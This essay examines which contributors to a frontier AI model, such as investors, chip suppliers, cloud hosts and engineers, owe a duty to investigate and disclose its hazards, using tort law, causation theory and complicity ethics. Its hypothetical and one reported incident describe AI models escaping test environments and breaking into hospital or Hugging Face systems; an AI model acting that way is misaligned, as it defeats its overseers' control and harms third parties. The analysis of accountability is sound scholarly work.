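# Which contributors to frontier AI development count as creators of its hazards

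## The question and the contributors behind a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single company, the training firm, decides to train it, runs the training and controls the result. But the firm relies on others for most of what goes into the model, including money, chips, data centres, data and published research, and it often brings in outsiders to test the model. On a common view, the training firm owes the public candid disclosure of its model's hazards, meaning the model's capacities or tendencies to cause serious harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. It is much less clear whether the other contributors owe the same.

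Suppose people discover, some weeks after a model's release, that it can break into hospital networks with very little human help. Investigators later find that several companies each had part of the evidence. The training firm's testers had twice seen the model get out of its test environment and had blamed a faulty configuration. The cloud host, whose machines ran the tests, had logs of the outgoing traffic. Engineers from the chip supplier, on site to keep the processors running, knew that the training run was far larger than the firm had announced. The investors had read in a board paper that management had brought the release forward against the advice of its own safety staff. None of them had all of this evidence. Which of them had a duty to disclose what they knew?

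To decide which companies created the hazard, one has to know what each supplied and what each was in a position to see. Whether a company knew something about the hazard seems too simple a test. It would treat the company that made the hazard the same as companies that happened to notice part of it, and it would give no guidance about a company that noticed nothing because it never looked.

### From money and chips to release

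Researchers have only recently begun to map who supplies whom in AI. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) described how chains of organisations linked by flows of data together produce what an AI system does. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) drew such chains as directed graphs, with an arrow from each component to whatever someone builds from it. It included only models and datasets, and left compute, the processing power used to train and run models, for later work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) listed six roles: infrastructure providers (which include suppliers of chips and data centres), data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms, and users. Investors have no role of their own in that list, but they do in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*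 (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a much larger map that used a language model to extract relationships between about 9,700 actors from more than 13,000 public documents.

Their dataset records links between organisations and does not list the components of any single model. Readers can still use it to trace a model from OpenAI, the firm behind ChatGPT, more or less from beginning to end, but the links date from different months.

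The first contribution is money. Press reports collected by Cen and colleagues put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at more than $13 billion. The reports from February 2026 differ on the size of the investment by Nvidia, the chip designer. One describes a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, and another describes a deal of roughly $20 billion. An investor ordinarily sees accounts, forecasts and whatever else it bargained for, but not the model.

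Nvidia also supplies chips, which other companies manufacture, and a cloud company often stands between the chip maker and the training firm. A chip designer can know how many processors it sold, and to whom, while remaining two steps away from the training run. The cloud host is closer and knows how many machines are running and for how long, though its contract may forbid it to look at what the customer is doing on them. OpenAI's best-known host is Microsoft, which also invests in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in its own products, so it has more chances to learn about OpenAI's work than a company that only rents out servers.

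OpenAI has relied on Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to produce and label training data. A labelling firm sees the questions its client wants answered, which may suggest which capabilities the client wants, but it does not see what the model later learns. Researchers who publish a method or a dataset may see even less, since an AI developer can use their work without telling them.

Training combines all this inside one firm, and the parts are then hard to separate. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare the outcome to a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined. An observer cannot easily work out which component gave a finished model which trait. So even a supplier that inspects its own contribution conscientiously may find nothing wrong with it, since the hazard may not exist until training is done.

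The people best placed to see it at that point are the engineers who run the training and the staff or contractors who test the result. Individual engineers hardly appear on the maps. Cen and colleagues analyse a network of organisations and drop individual people from it. Testing has left a public record, though. In July 2026, according to press reports in the dataset, pre-release OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After testing, developers release their models, partly through other firms. IBM builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has accessed them through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

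Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor in such a chain cannot see. An actor generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about companies that build applications on AI services, but the point also applies to companies further up the chain.

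The 2026 map is fairly reliable for the links it contains. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand against the original documents and confirmed 45 in every field; four sources were no longer available, and one link had the wrong status. But around 80% of the links in any given month rest on a single document, and private deals are missing altogether. The missing deals matter especially here, because a private contract usually settles whether a cloud host may inspect a customer's work or an investor may read a company's safety reports. The map can therefore show that Microsoft was connected to OpenAI, but not what Microsoft knew.

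Cen and colleagues also measured concentration, which helps show whether a training firm could have obtained what it needed elsewhere. The compute and hardware part of the network includes 740 companies, but its links are as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares of them. The investment part includes 2,020 companies, and the equivalent figure is about 83. These figures are based on counts of reported relationships, so they don't directly measure sales.

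### Why making a hazard binds more than knowing of one

The hospital example involves two different duties. A knower's duty is to warn others, and a person owes it only because he knows of a hazard and can easily say so. A person owes a creator's duty because he made the hazard, and it requires him to investigate the hazard as well as warn those exposed to it.

Nora Freeman Engstrom retells an old legal illustration of the difference in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors discuss recent scholarship. On a Friday afternoon Mel lends his car to his neighbour Fielding, reasonably believing that it is in good repair. That evening Mel's wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish earlier in the day, but Mel says nothing to Fielding. On Saturday the brakes fail and Fielding is hurt. Mel did nothing wrong in lending the car, but he is subject to liability for not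 warning Fielding afterwards.

If a passer-by overheard the wife's remark through an open window, and he knows Fielding and has a telephone, he ought to call. Most people would think badly of him if he didn't. But he need not test the brakes, and if he learns that somebody else has already called, he need do nothing more. Mel, by contrast, has to ask his wife exactly what she felt if the remark was vague, and he can't assume that she will make the call. If the car needs towing to a garage, it would be strange to charge the passer-by.

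Mel should have to do so much more partly because Fielding is in danger from something Mel chose to do. A training firm likewise exposes people to its model for its own purposes, and many of them never agreed to it and get nothing from it. Somebody has to pay for finding out how dangerous the model is, and it seems unfair to charge the people at risk or bystanders.

Another reason concerns incentives more than fairness. If only those who knew of a hazard had a duty to disclose it, a company's safest policy would be to run no tests, since it would then have nothing to disclose. A duty to investigate removes that incentive, but it can't reasonably apply to everybody, because nobody can investigate everything. It is natural to assign the duty to those who created the hazard.

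The distinction matters little when the facts are known and giving a warning is easy, because the two duties then require nearly the same thing. If the cloud host's logs had shown beyond doubt that the hospitals were in danger, and one message would have prevented the disaster, the host would probably have had almost as strong a duty to send it as the training firm. The duties differ more before anyone knows of the danger, when someone has to look for it, and after the warning has been given, if the hazard remains.

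### Section 39 and continuing risk

American law has a version of this idea. It usually imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, a summary of American accident law published by the American Law Institute, makes an exception. When someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, and the harm is "of a type characteristic of the conduct", that person must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise it. The rule applies even if the earlier conduct was blameless, so a firm that took all reasonable care in training a model could still have this duty when the danger appears.

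Ignorance of a risk does not necessarily excuse an actor. The first version of the rule, from 1934, covered an actor who later "realizes or should realize" the risk. This wording removes some of the incentive to avoid learning about risks, though it does not require testing.

The most suggestive example for AI in Engstrom's Jotwell review is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. A doctor who implanted one before its dangers were known has a duty to warn the patient once they are. The doctor has this duty even though he was one contributor among several and did not design or manufacture the device.

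Another example points the opposite way. Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, upset at the result, slips and falls down several rows of stairs. Mike would not have been on those stairs without Bill, but section 39 gives Bill no duty to help him, because falling is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game. A person can therefore cause a harm without having to answer for it. It is unclear whether a chip supplier is more like the doctor or Bill, because none of Engstrom's examples involves somebody who supplied only an ingredient, and the "characteristic" risks of selling processors could be described narrowly or broadly.

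It would be a mistake to rely heavily on section 39. It covers physical harm, so it would not apply to a model that emptied bank accounts. It also establishes only that a duty exists, and a driver whose car stalls on the road may reasonably decide to stay put without breaching that duty. Courts seldom use the section. Engstrom, drawing on work by Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal, reports that thirty-two American jurisdictions have adopted the continuing-risk rule, but only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite it often. Everywhere else, fewer than ten cases have relied on it. The three scholars found many cases in which the rule would have applied but nobody raised it, which suggests that it is rarely used more because lawyers have forgotten it than because judges dislike it.

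Legal scholars also disagree about how exceptional the rule is. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, treat duties that arise from earlier risk-creating conduct as conventional negligence. On their view, Mel's case needs no exception, because lending the car and then keeping quiet is just a careless way of lending a car. Either way, much depends on what "create" means. Stapleton (2009) notes that the *Restatement* uses "creating a risk" to mark where a duty begins in negligence generally, since section 7 presumes a duty whenever conduct creates a risk of physical harm. She thinks this scheme is only superficially clear and questions whether its terminology is consistent. The word is easy enough to apply to a lone driver, but applying it is most of the difficulty when a model has several dozen suppliers.

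### The problem of many hands

Political theorists found the same difficulty in government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

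Thompson later wrote, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), that when only the organisation takes the blame, its members come out either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. He advised describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps no single person caused an enormous oil spill, but it may be possible to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions while drilling the well. The same approach works for the hospital example, where "who decided that two escapes from the test environment were a configuration error?" surely has an answer, even though "who made the model dangerous?" has no obvious one.

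Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She argued that groups and organisations usually build computer systems, often from components that someone else wrote, so when a system fails there may be no one person who can account for it. She also noticed that software vendors claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for what those products did. Cobbe and colleagues, who draw on her work, think the problem has since become harder. The vendors Nissenbaum described assembled the components into one product, whereas now each company may keep control of its own component and rent it out as a service, and often nobody is in charge of the whole.

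Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems that can arise here. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The hospital example could be described either way. If no company had enough evidence to recognise the danger, and none had a duty to look for more, there is a void. If the investors are responsible for the hurried release and the testers for the bad diagnosis, responsibility is only fragmented, which is much less troubling.

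### The training firm as the baseline

The making of a frontier model is somewhat more centralized than the chains that worry Cobbe and colleagues, because one firm assembles the model. That firm chose to make it, could examine it before anyone outside was exposed, and could have decided not to release it. No other contributor is obviously in the same position. An investor may have influenced the firm's decision without ever seeing the model. A cloud host could perhaps have cut off the machines, but without knowing of a reason to do so. An engineer may have seen everything but made none of the decisions.

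The training firm is therefore a sensible baseline. If anybody owes a creator's duty, it does, and the other contributors can be judged by how closely their positions resemble the firm's. This doesn't assume that the others owe nothing. After the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil, the American government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating the victims. Four years later, Thompson noted, investigations and court cases had still not entirely settled which of the several companies involved were responsible for the spill, and the public had needed somebody to act in the meantime.

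A duty to investigate also does little good if it falls on someone who has no access to the thing under investigation. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the European Union's AI Act under which a customer who put an AI service to an unintended use could become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it. The customer could not have complied, and the provider, which could have, would have had no such duty.

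The training firm has blind spots too, however. It has an accountability horizon like everyone else, and Hopkins, Cen and colleagues point out that a model's developer may not know how its suppliers' components relate to one another. For example, two datasets from different sources may overlap and leave the model overconfident about whatever they share. Contributors will then hold some of the evidence about a hazard. In the hospital example, the cloud host had traffic logs from which the testers might have concluded that their configuration was not at fault. A firm with a creator's duty would have had to ask for those logs.

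## How to measure what each contributor causes

One way to compare the other contributors with the training firm is by how much each caused. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for this, and a hypothetical training run can show where their results differ.

Suppose a training run needs one AI firm, one chip supplier and at least 60 engineers. Only one company makes suitable chips, and it sells them to the firm. The firm assigns 100 equally skilled engineers, so any 60 of them could have finished the run. The run produces a model with a serious hazard.

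### The but-for test

Under the traditional test, a person's act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, says philosophers and lawyers generally treat this test as the gold standard. By this test, the training firm caused the run because nobody else was going to start it, and the chip supplier also caused it because there were no other chips.

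The but-for test implies that none of the 100 engineers caused the training run, because if any one of them had refused to take part, the other 99 would have finished it. Each could truthfully say that the model would exist without her, even though the run needed engineers. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes a rescue that raises the same problem. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Any two of them could lift it, but all three do, so the but-for test implies that none of them helped to rescue him.

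The engineers caused the run as a group. So did any 41 of them, because if those 41 had walked out, only 59 would have remained, too few for the run. But the problem of many hands is about particular people, and this leaves open whether any particular engineer caused the run.

### The NESS test

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a better test in 1959, which the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed and named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Sander Beckers's *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) quotes the requirement that a cause be "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". In practice, one looks for a set of things that really happened and were together enough to produce the outcome, then checks whether the set would still be enough without the act in question.

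The firm, the chips, one engineer and any 59 of her colleagues are enough for a run. Without her, the group has only 59 engineers, which is too few, so she is a cause. The test lets us leave the other 40 engineers out of the group, even though they were present. Wright called this weak necessity, to distinguish it from the strong necessity that the but-for test requires.

The NESS test therefore correctly counts the engineers and the walkers as causes, but it counts nearly everybody else too. By this test, the firm, the chip supplier and each of the 100 engineers are all causes, and so is the electricity company if the run needed its power. The test doesn't show how an engineer's contribution compares with the firm's.

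In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern objected that the test looks formal but never defines what makes a set "sufficient". The omission doesn't matter in the example so far, but it becomes a problem once we add a second chip maker.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a responsibility score between 0 and 1. Something that is not a cause scores 0, and a cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters must switch sides before any one voter can decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the winner's six voters is already decisive and scores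 1.

The same method applies to engineers. Forty others would have to leave before the run depended on any one engineer, so k is 40 and each engineer scores 1/41. The run already depends on the firm and on the sole chip supplier, so k is 0 for each and both score 1.

This looks like progress, because most people would agree that an engineer's part was much smaller than the firm's. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure has matched, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But the scores are not shares of a total. In the example they add up to about 4.4, and Halpern warned in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. An engineer's score of one forty-first therefore can't be used to calculate how much disclosure the engineer owes the public.

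The score also depends heavily on how many people the firm hired. Each engineer would score 1 if there were 60 of them and 1/2 if there were 61. With 100, each scores 1/41, although an engineer's work may be the same in every case. A firm could lower everyone's score by hiring people it didn't need.

A contributor's score also depends on the outcome in question. Suppose one engineer wrote the exercises from which the model learned to break into networks, and nobody else would have written them. She still scores 1/41 for the training run, but 1 for that capability. Describing a failure more narrowly, as Thompson advises, therefore makes a large difference to the score.

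Chockler and Halpern did not claim that their score measures moral responsibility, which they say also depends on a person's intentions and what else he could have done. Their separate measure, blame, accounts for what a person believed before acting. It is his expected responsibility score over the situations he thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man who fires it has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a sole chip supplier might sell to ten firms knowing that exactly one of them will train a dangerous model, with no idea which. Its degree of blame for each sale would be 1/10, even for the sale to the firm that trained the model.

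### A rival chip maker

In a variation of this case, a second company makes equally good chips and would have sold them to the firm if the first had refused. The first company sells, so the second never has to.

Under the but-for test, the actual supplier no longer caused the training run, although it did exactly what it did before. If each company was ready to replace the other, whichever made the sale would not count as a cause. This seems wrong, because the model was trained on chips that one of them supplied.

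The NESS test still counts the actual supplier as a cause, but it may also count the rival. The firm, 60 engineers and the rival's readiness to sell seem to be enough for a run, since the rival would have supplied the chips if the actual supplier had not. The rival's readiness is a necessary part of that group, so a company that sold nothing would then be a cause of the run. A defender of the test can sensibly reply that only delivered chips count, but that reply depends on a definition of "sufficient" that the test does not contain.

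Chockler and Halpern address the problem with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Their model records whose rock hit the bottle as well as who threw. If one holds fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the breaking depends on Suzy alone, so she scores 1 and he scores 0. Similarly, if one holds fixed that the rival delivered no chips, the actual supplier keeps its score of 1.

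That result depends on how one builds the model. If the model records only who threw, Suzy's score falls to 1/2, because her throw matters only if Billy doesn't throw. Her score also falls to 1/2 in the more detailed model if one excludes far-fetched possibilities, such as a perfectly accurate thrower missing. Chockler and Halpern discuss all these versions, and in their introduction they give Suzy 1/2.

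The simpler model is easy to reject for the chip makers because it would also give 1/2 to the rival that sold nothing. The choice between the other two depends on the facts. A rival that intends to deliver may find that its factories are fully booked, or that the firm's software runs badly on its chips. A scenario in which the supplier refuses and the rival fails to replace it is then quite plausible, so a score of 1 seems right for the supplier. If the rival had the chips ready to ship, 1/2 would be easier to defend, and with two such rivals the score would be 1/3.

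Two facts about a supplier are easy to confuse here. One is whether its chips went into the model, and no number of rivals can change that. The other is its replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have supplied the same thing. This depends almost entirely on other companies, and a supplier might not know it about itself. (Whether replaceability excuses anyone is a moral question, which no causal test can settle.)

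Replaceability is also usually partial. If the rival would have needed a year to fill the order, the actual supplier caused the model to arrive a year earlier than it otherwise would have. That could matter a great deal if hospitals would have spent the year repairing their networks.

In the original example, with only one chip maker, the supplier and the training firm get the same result on all three tests, since both are but-for causes, both are NESS causes and both score 1. Yet the supplier had none of the control over the model that makes the firm the baseline, and it may have known nothing about the model except the size of the order. Neither difference affects the scores, which depend only on whether the run could have happened without each of them. If the firm owes a creator's duty and the supplier does not, the reason must be something these tests don't measure.

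### Whether causation has degrees

A better measure might separate them. Braham and van Hees tried to build one from the NESS test. For each person, they count the sufficient groups in which that person's act is necessary, then divide by the sum of everyone's counts, so that the shares add up to 1.

Measuring each member's share of causation by counting only the winning groups with no spare members, meaning members whose votes the group doesn't need, can give absurd results. Suppose a committee of five passes a proposal if the first member supports it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. This measure gives the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, even though she could have passed the proposal alone. If groups with spare members are allowed, and each member is credited with every winning group that would lose without them, the first member gets 11/23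 and each of the others gets 3/23.

For the training run, Braham and van Hees's preferred formula gives the firm about 4.0%, the sole chip supplier about 4.0% and each of the 100 engineers about 0.9%, or about 92% for the engineers together. The firm's share is 4.4 times an engineer's, compared with 41 times under Chockler and Halpern's scores. Braham and van Hees point out that Chockler and Halpern measure the extent to which there were other causes, which is a different quantity, so both figures may be correct. But anyone hoping to infer an engineer's duties from her causal contribution would have to choose between the two measures, and both still give the firm and its supplier equal scores.

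Braham and van Hees also give a contributor a larger share when it performs more of the actions, but this may not break the tie, because the shares depend on how finely each contributor's conduct is divided. They imagine three companies that each pour a different toxin into a river, any one of which would have killed the fish. Each company's share is a third. If one company takes over another's business and pours in both toxins, they think its share should be two thirds, because it now performs two of the three actions. A training firm decides on the run, carries it out and releases the model, so on this approach it might get three times the share of a supplier that made one sale. But the firm's lawyers could divide the supplier's conduct just as finely, into designing the chips, allocating them to this customer and sending engineers to keep them running.

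A different kind of measure has a better chance of separating the firm from its supplier. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, distinguish measures of how necessary a cause was from measures of how close it came to being enough. A forest fire needs oxygen, but oxygen is always present in forests and seldom leads to a fire. Lightning was less necessary if a careless smoker could also have started the fire, but it came much closer to being enough. Chips are perhaps more like oxygen, since most chip sales do not lead to a dangerous model, and a firm's decision to train one is more like lightning. A measure of how close each came to being enough would therefore rank the firm above its supplier, but a measure of necessity would not.

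*Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, uses the same conflict to argue that causation has no degrees to measure. It describes a dish with a lot of black beans, which the cook could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which she could not. The beans contributed more in the sense of quantity and the cilantro in the sense of being irreplaceable, and there seems to be no answer to which contributed more overall.

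Alex Kaiserman takes a more moderate position, according to Baron and colleagues. He thinks causes produce an effect together, as Alice and Bob might surround a tree together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. He has also argued that "more of a cause" can refer to several different quantities, and that which one is best depends only on what one wants to use it for.

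Baron and colleagues would drop the idea of degrees of causation. They argue that we can judge responsibility directly from whatever makes one person "more of a cause" than another, such as being harder to replace, so degrees of causation add nothing. Their example is a paper by several authors. One had the idea and did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks that anybody could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. We can be grateful to each for what they contributed without knowing who caused the paper most. Baron and colleagues are also sceptical of evidence from surveys. In one set of experiments, people who gave middling answers about whether something was a cause were also less confident, which suggests that they were unsure whether it was a cause at all.

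Demirtas (2022) disagrees, arguing in *Causation comes in degrees* that much ordinary thought depends on a graded notion of causation, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution.

Bernstein accepts that some causes contribute more than others, but doubts that any leading theory of causation captures the differences that matter morally. She compares two pairs of assassins. In both cases each assassin fires once and the victim dies, but in the first a single bullet would have been enough, while in the second it takes two. One could think that each assassin did more in the first case, because his bullet was enough by itself, or in the second, because the death depended on him. Bernstein thinks that both views are reasonable and that the concept of causation doesn't settle which is right. Chockler and Halpern's formula fits the second view, since it gives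 each assassin 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. For the same reason, it gives the engineers higher scores when there are no more of them than needed.

Another of her cases is closer to the chip supplier. A scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad, meaning only to test it, and a politician breaks into the control system and presses the button. The scientist supplied far more of the energy, and small changes in how he placed the weapon would have altered the launch more than small changes in how the politician pressed the button. Still, the politician seems more responsible for the launch. Bernstein admits that his malice explains part of this, but she thinks the amount of energy somebody supplies is often morally irrelevant anyway. Chips likewise do far more of the physical work of training than the executive who approves the run.

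For assigning duties, it seems best to follow Baron and colleagues' advice without deciding whether they are right about causation. One can then say that a chip supplier was irreplaceable but saw nothing, or that an engineer saw everything but could have been replaced, which a single causal score would hide.

### The leather-spray judgment

Courts have to rule on liability even though philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure causal contribution. In the *Lederspray-Urteil* (leather-spray judgment) of 1990, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had to decide whether company directors could escape liability because the others would have outvoted any one of them who dissented.

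From late 1980 a maker of shoe and leather sprays received reports that customers were coughing, feverish and short of breath after using them. Many had fluid in their lungs, and some went into intensive care. The company changed its formula and went back to an earlier resin supplier, but the reports continued. On 12 May 1981 its four managing directors held a special meeting. The chief chemist told them there was no sign that the sprays were toxic, and they agreed to commission more tests and improve the warnings on the cans. They would consider a recall only if the tests showed a real defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The heads of two sales subsidiaries adopted the same policy. The company began a recall in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened. By then there had been 38 more injuries for which the trial court convicted the directors.

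German courts ordinarily apply a but-for test to omissions, asking whether the harm would not have occurred if the accused had acted as he should. The BGH kept that test and declined to adopt a looser one, favoured by many scholars, that requires only that acting would have reduced the risk. Because the company needed a majority of its directors to order a recall, each director could say under the but-for test that his own vote would have changed nothing.

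The BGH nevertheless held them liable. It ruled that a director who fails to do his part towards a recall that the company ought to order helps to cause the company's failure to order it, even if the other directors would have blocked the recall. It also ruled that directors who unanimously decide against such a recall are jointly liable for the injuries that follow. It upheld suspended prison sentences of 18 months for two of the parent company's directors and one year for the head of one subsidiary, and a fine for the head of the other. It acquitted the chief chemist, whom the trial court had fined for aiding them.

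If a recall needed three of the four directors' votes, each director would score 1/3 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, since two others would have had to support the recall before his vote mattered. (This ignores a special rule about outvoting one of the directors.) The BGH did not reduce anybody's liability in this way. It also did not require the prosecution to identify the harmful ingredient, which nobody ever did. The court considered it enough that the spray had made people ill and that the trial court had properly ruled out other causes. That part of the judgment suggests that a court could find that a model caused harm without identifying which of its components was responsible.

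The judgment is less helpful on suppliers. The BGH first found that the directors had a duty to protect customers because their companies had put a dangerous product on the market. Only then did it ask whether each director's failure to act was a cause of the injuries. The ruling therefore stops people who already share a duty from using one another's votes as an excuse, but it does not show who has the duty, and the resin suppliers were not among the defendants. By the same reasoning, an engineer who shared a duty to disclose with 99 colleagues could not excuse herself by saying that they would have stayed silent. But unlike managing directors, who vote on whether to recall a product, most engineers have no vote on whether to release a model.

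## When a causal contribution brings a creator's duty

Causal tests could not distinguish the training firm from its only chip supplier. Lawyers and philosophers have suggested several other factors that could make one answerable and not the other. These are easier to compare in a simpler case than that of a frontier model.

Suppose a private laboratory is breeding a strain of flu that spreads unusually easily, in the hope of developing a vaccine before such a strain appears in nature. A company sells the laboratory freezers for its samples. The freezers work perfectly, and the research would have been impossible without freezers. The people living nearby don't know about the virus. The laboratory plainly owes them a creator's duty to find out how dangerous the strain is and tell them. Does the freezer company owe them the same duty?

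Most people would probably say no. But they could have several reasons, some of which no longer apply if the company designed the freezers for this virus or knew what they were for.

### The laboratory's own decision

Hart and Honoré, whose work led to the NESS test, also argued that responsibility for an outcome usually passes to a later person who brings it about by a free, deliberate and informed act. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on their view in *Kennedy (no 2)*, one of the cases that *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses. Kennedy had handed a syringe of heroin to a man who injected himself and died. Because the man's decision was voluntary and informed, the law did not treat Kennedy as the cause of his death. The freezer company could likewise argue that it only sold freezers, and that the laboratory chose to breed the virus, knowing what it was doing.

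Honoré defended this limit partly by pointing out what would happen without it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a student who passed an exam would have to share the achievement equally with her parents, her teacher, her doctor and whoever paid her grant. The limit also seems to match how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on psychology experiments to argue that Hart and Honoré were right about how much abnormal events and deliberate choices matter in everyday judgments of causation. Critics answer that a method may explain events well and still be a bad way to decide who is responsible for them.

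Another reply, based on foresight, is that a later act does not relieve someone of responsibility if the danger of that act was what made his own conduct risky. A decorator who leaves a client's front door open can hardly excuse himself by saying that the burglar acted freely, since burglars are the reason for shutting it. Lawyers ask whether the harm was "within the risk", but the risk can be hard to describe. If someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, so that a walker has to go along a canal and falls in, her injury is clearly within the risk. If a passer-by throws her in, the answer depends on whether the risk of being pushed differs from the risk of falling, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

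The freezer company's risk is just as hard to describe. "A customer may do something dangerous" is too broad, because it covers everyone who sells anything. "This laboratory may use our freezers to breed contagious flu" fits the case exactly, but the company could have had that risk in mind only if it knew, or should have known, what its customer did.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that courts do not really follow Hart and Honoré's formula. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer's shot kills the hostage, the law still holds the gunman responsible, although the officer fired deliberately. The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the more predictable the later act was, and the more strongly the earlier act prompted it, the less the later act relieves the first person of responsibility.

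In *Wallace*, for example, a woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept. His injuries left him in constant pain, and once doctors had ruled out any improvement he obtained euthanasia in Belgium. His decision was about as deliberate and informed as a decision can be. On Feinberg's approach his attacker was still responsible for his death, because nothing less than the ruin of his life would have brought him to it. (The jury did not convict her of murder.)

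Feinberg's two considerations support opposite conclusions about a supplier. A freezer company that knows its customer plans to breed the virus can expect him to do it, but selling him a freezer hardly prompts him to.

The laboratory knows what it is breeding, but a firm training a frontier model may learn what the model can do only afterwards. The firm chose freely and deliberately to train the model, but it wasn't informed about the particular hazard, so a supplier can't rely entirely on Hart and Honoré's formula. Still, the firm's ignorance is a poor reason to give the job of investigating to a supplier that knew even less.

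### Taking part in a joint project

Hart and Honoré were concerned with people who act one after another, whereas Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, writes about people who act together. His main example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many thousands of airmen that no individual made any difference to the firestorm. Kutz holds all of them accountable anyway, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an airman afterwards owes, among other things, regret, confession and self-scrutiny, which we would not expect from someone who was at home in Iowa at the time.

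The state of mind that matters to Kutz is an intention to do one's part in a group activity. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains this with Kutz's example of a picnic where one person buys the wine and another buys the cheese. The shop that sold the wine does not intend to take part in the picnic. Likewise, the freezer company intends to sell freezers, not to help breed a virus, and would sell them just as willingly to an ice-cream factory.

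Kutz would not excuse every contributor so easily. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may dislike what the company does, but Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with it. Kutz also imagines Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but does research, funded by the Defense Department, in a university laboratory on a technology likely to have military uses. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

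If the freezer company's engineers had spent months designing storage for this particular virus, the company would look much more like Miriam, because nobody could explain their work without mentioning the virus.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since people can thoroughly deceive themselves about what they are taking part in. She asks instead whether a person's description of his job is coherent given the practices he is involved in. That seems a better test for companies, whose intentions are hard to establish and which have reason to describe them favourably. For example, "We only sell freezers" is a coherent description of a company that sells the same freezer to everyone, but an odd one if the company built a storage system specifically for one virus.

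### Complicity and enabling

Kutz regards taking part as only the threshold of accountability. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) compare people past that threshold in more detail. They define complicity as a secondary causal contribution to someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, since each is a principal and bears full responsibility. Someone who overlooks a wrong may be less than complicit, because he contributes nothing to it.

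According to Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, a contributor is complicit in a wrong only if her contribution was neither involuntary nor accidental. She must also have known that she was contributing and that there was something wrong with what she was contributing to, or have been culpably ignorant of these facts. She need not have wanted the wrong to happen. How complicit she is depends on factors such as how central her contribution was, how close it was to the wrong, whether she could reverse it, whether she helped plan the wrong, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* combines these factors in a formula under which a contributor who shares none of the purpose can still be to blame.

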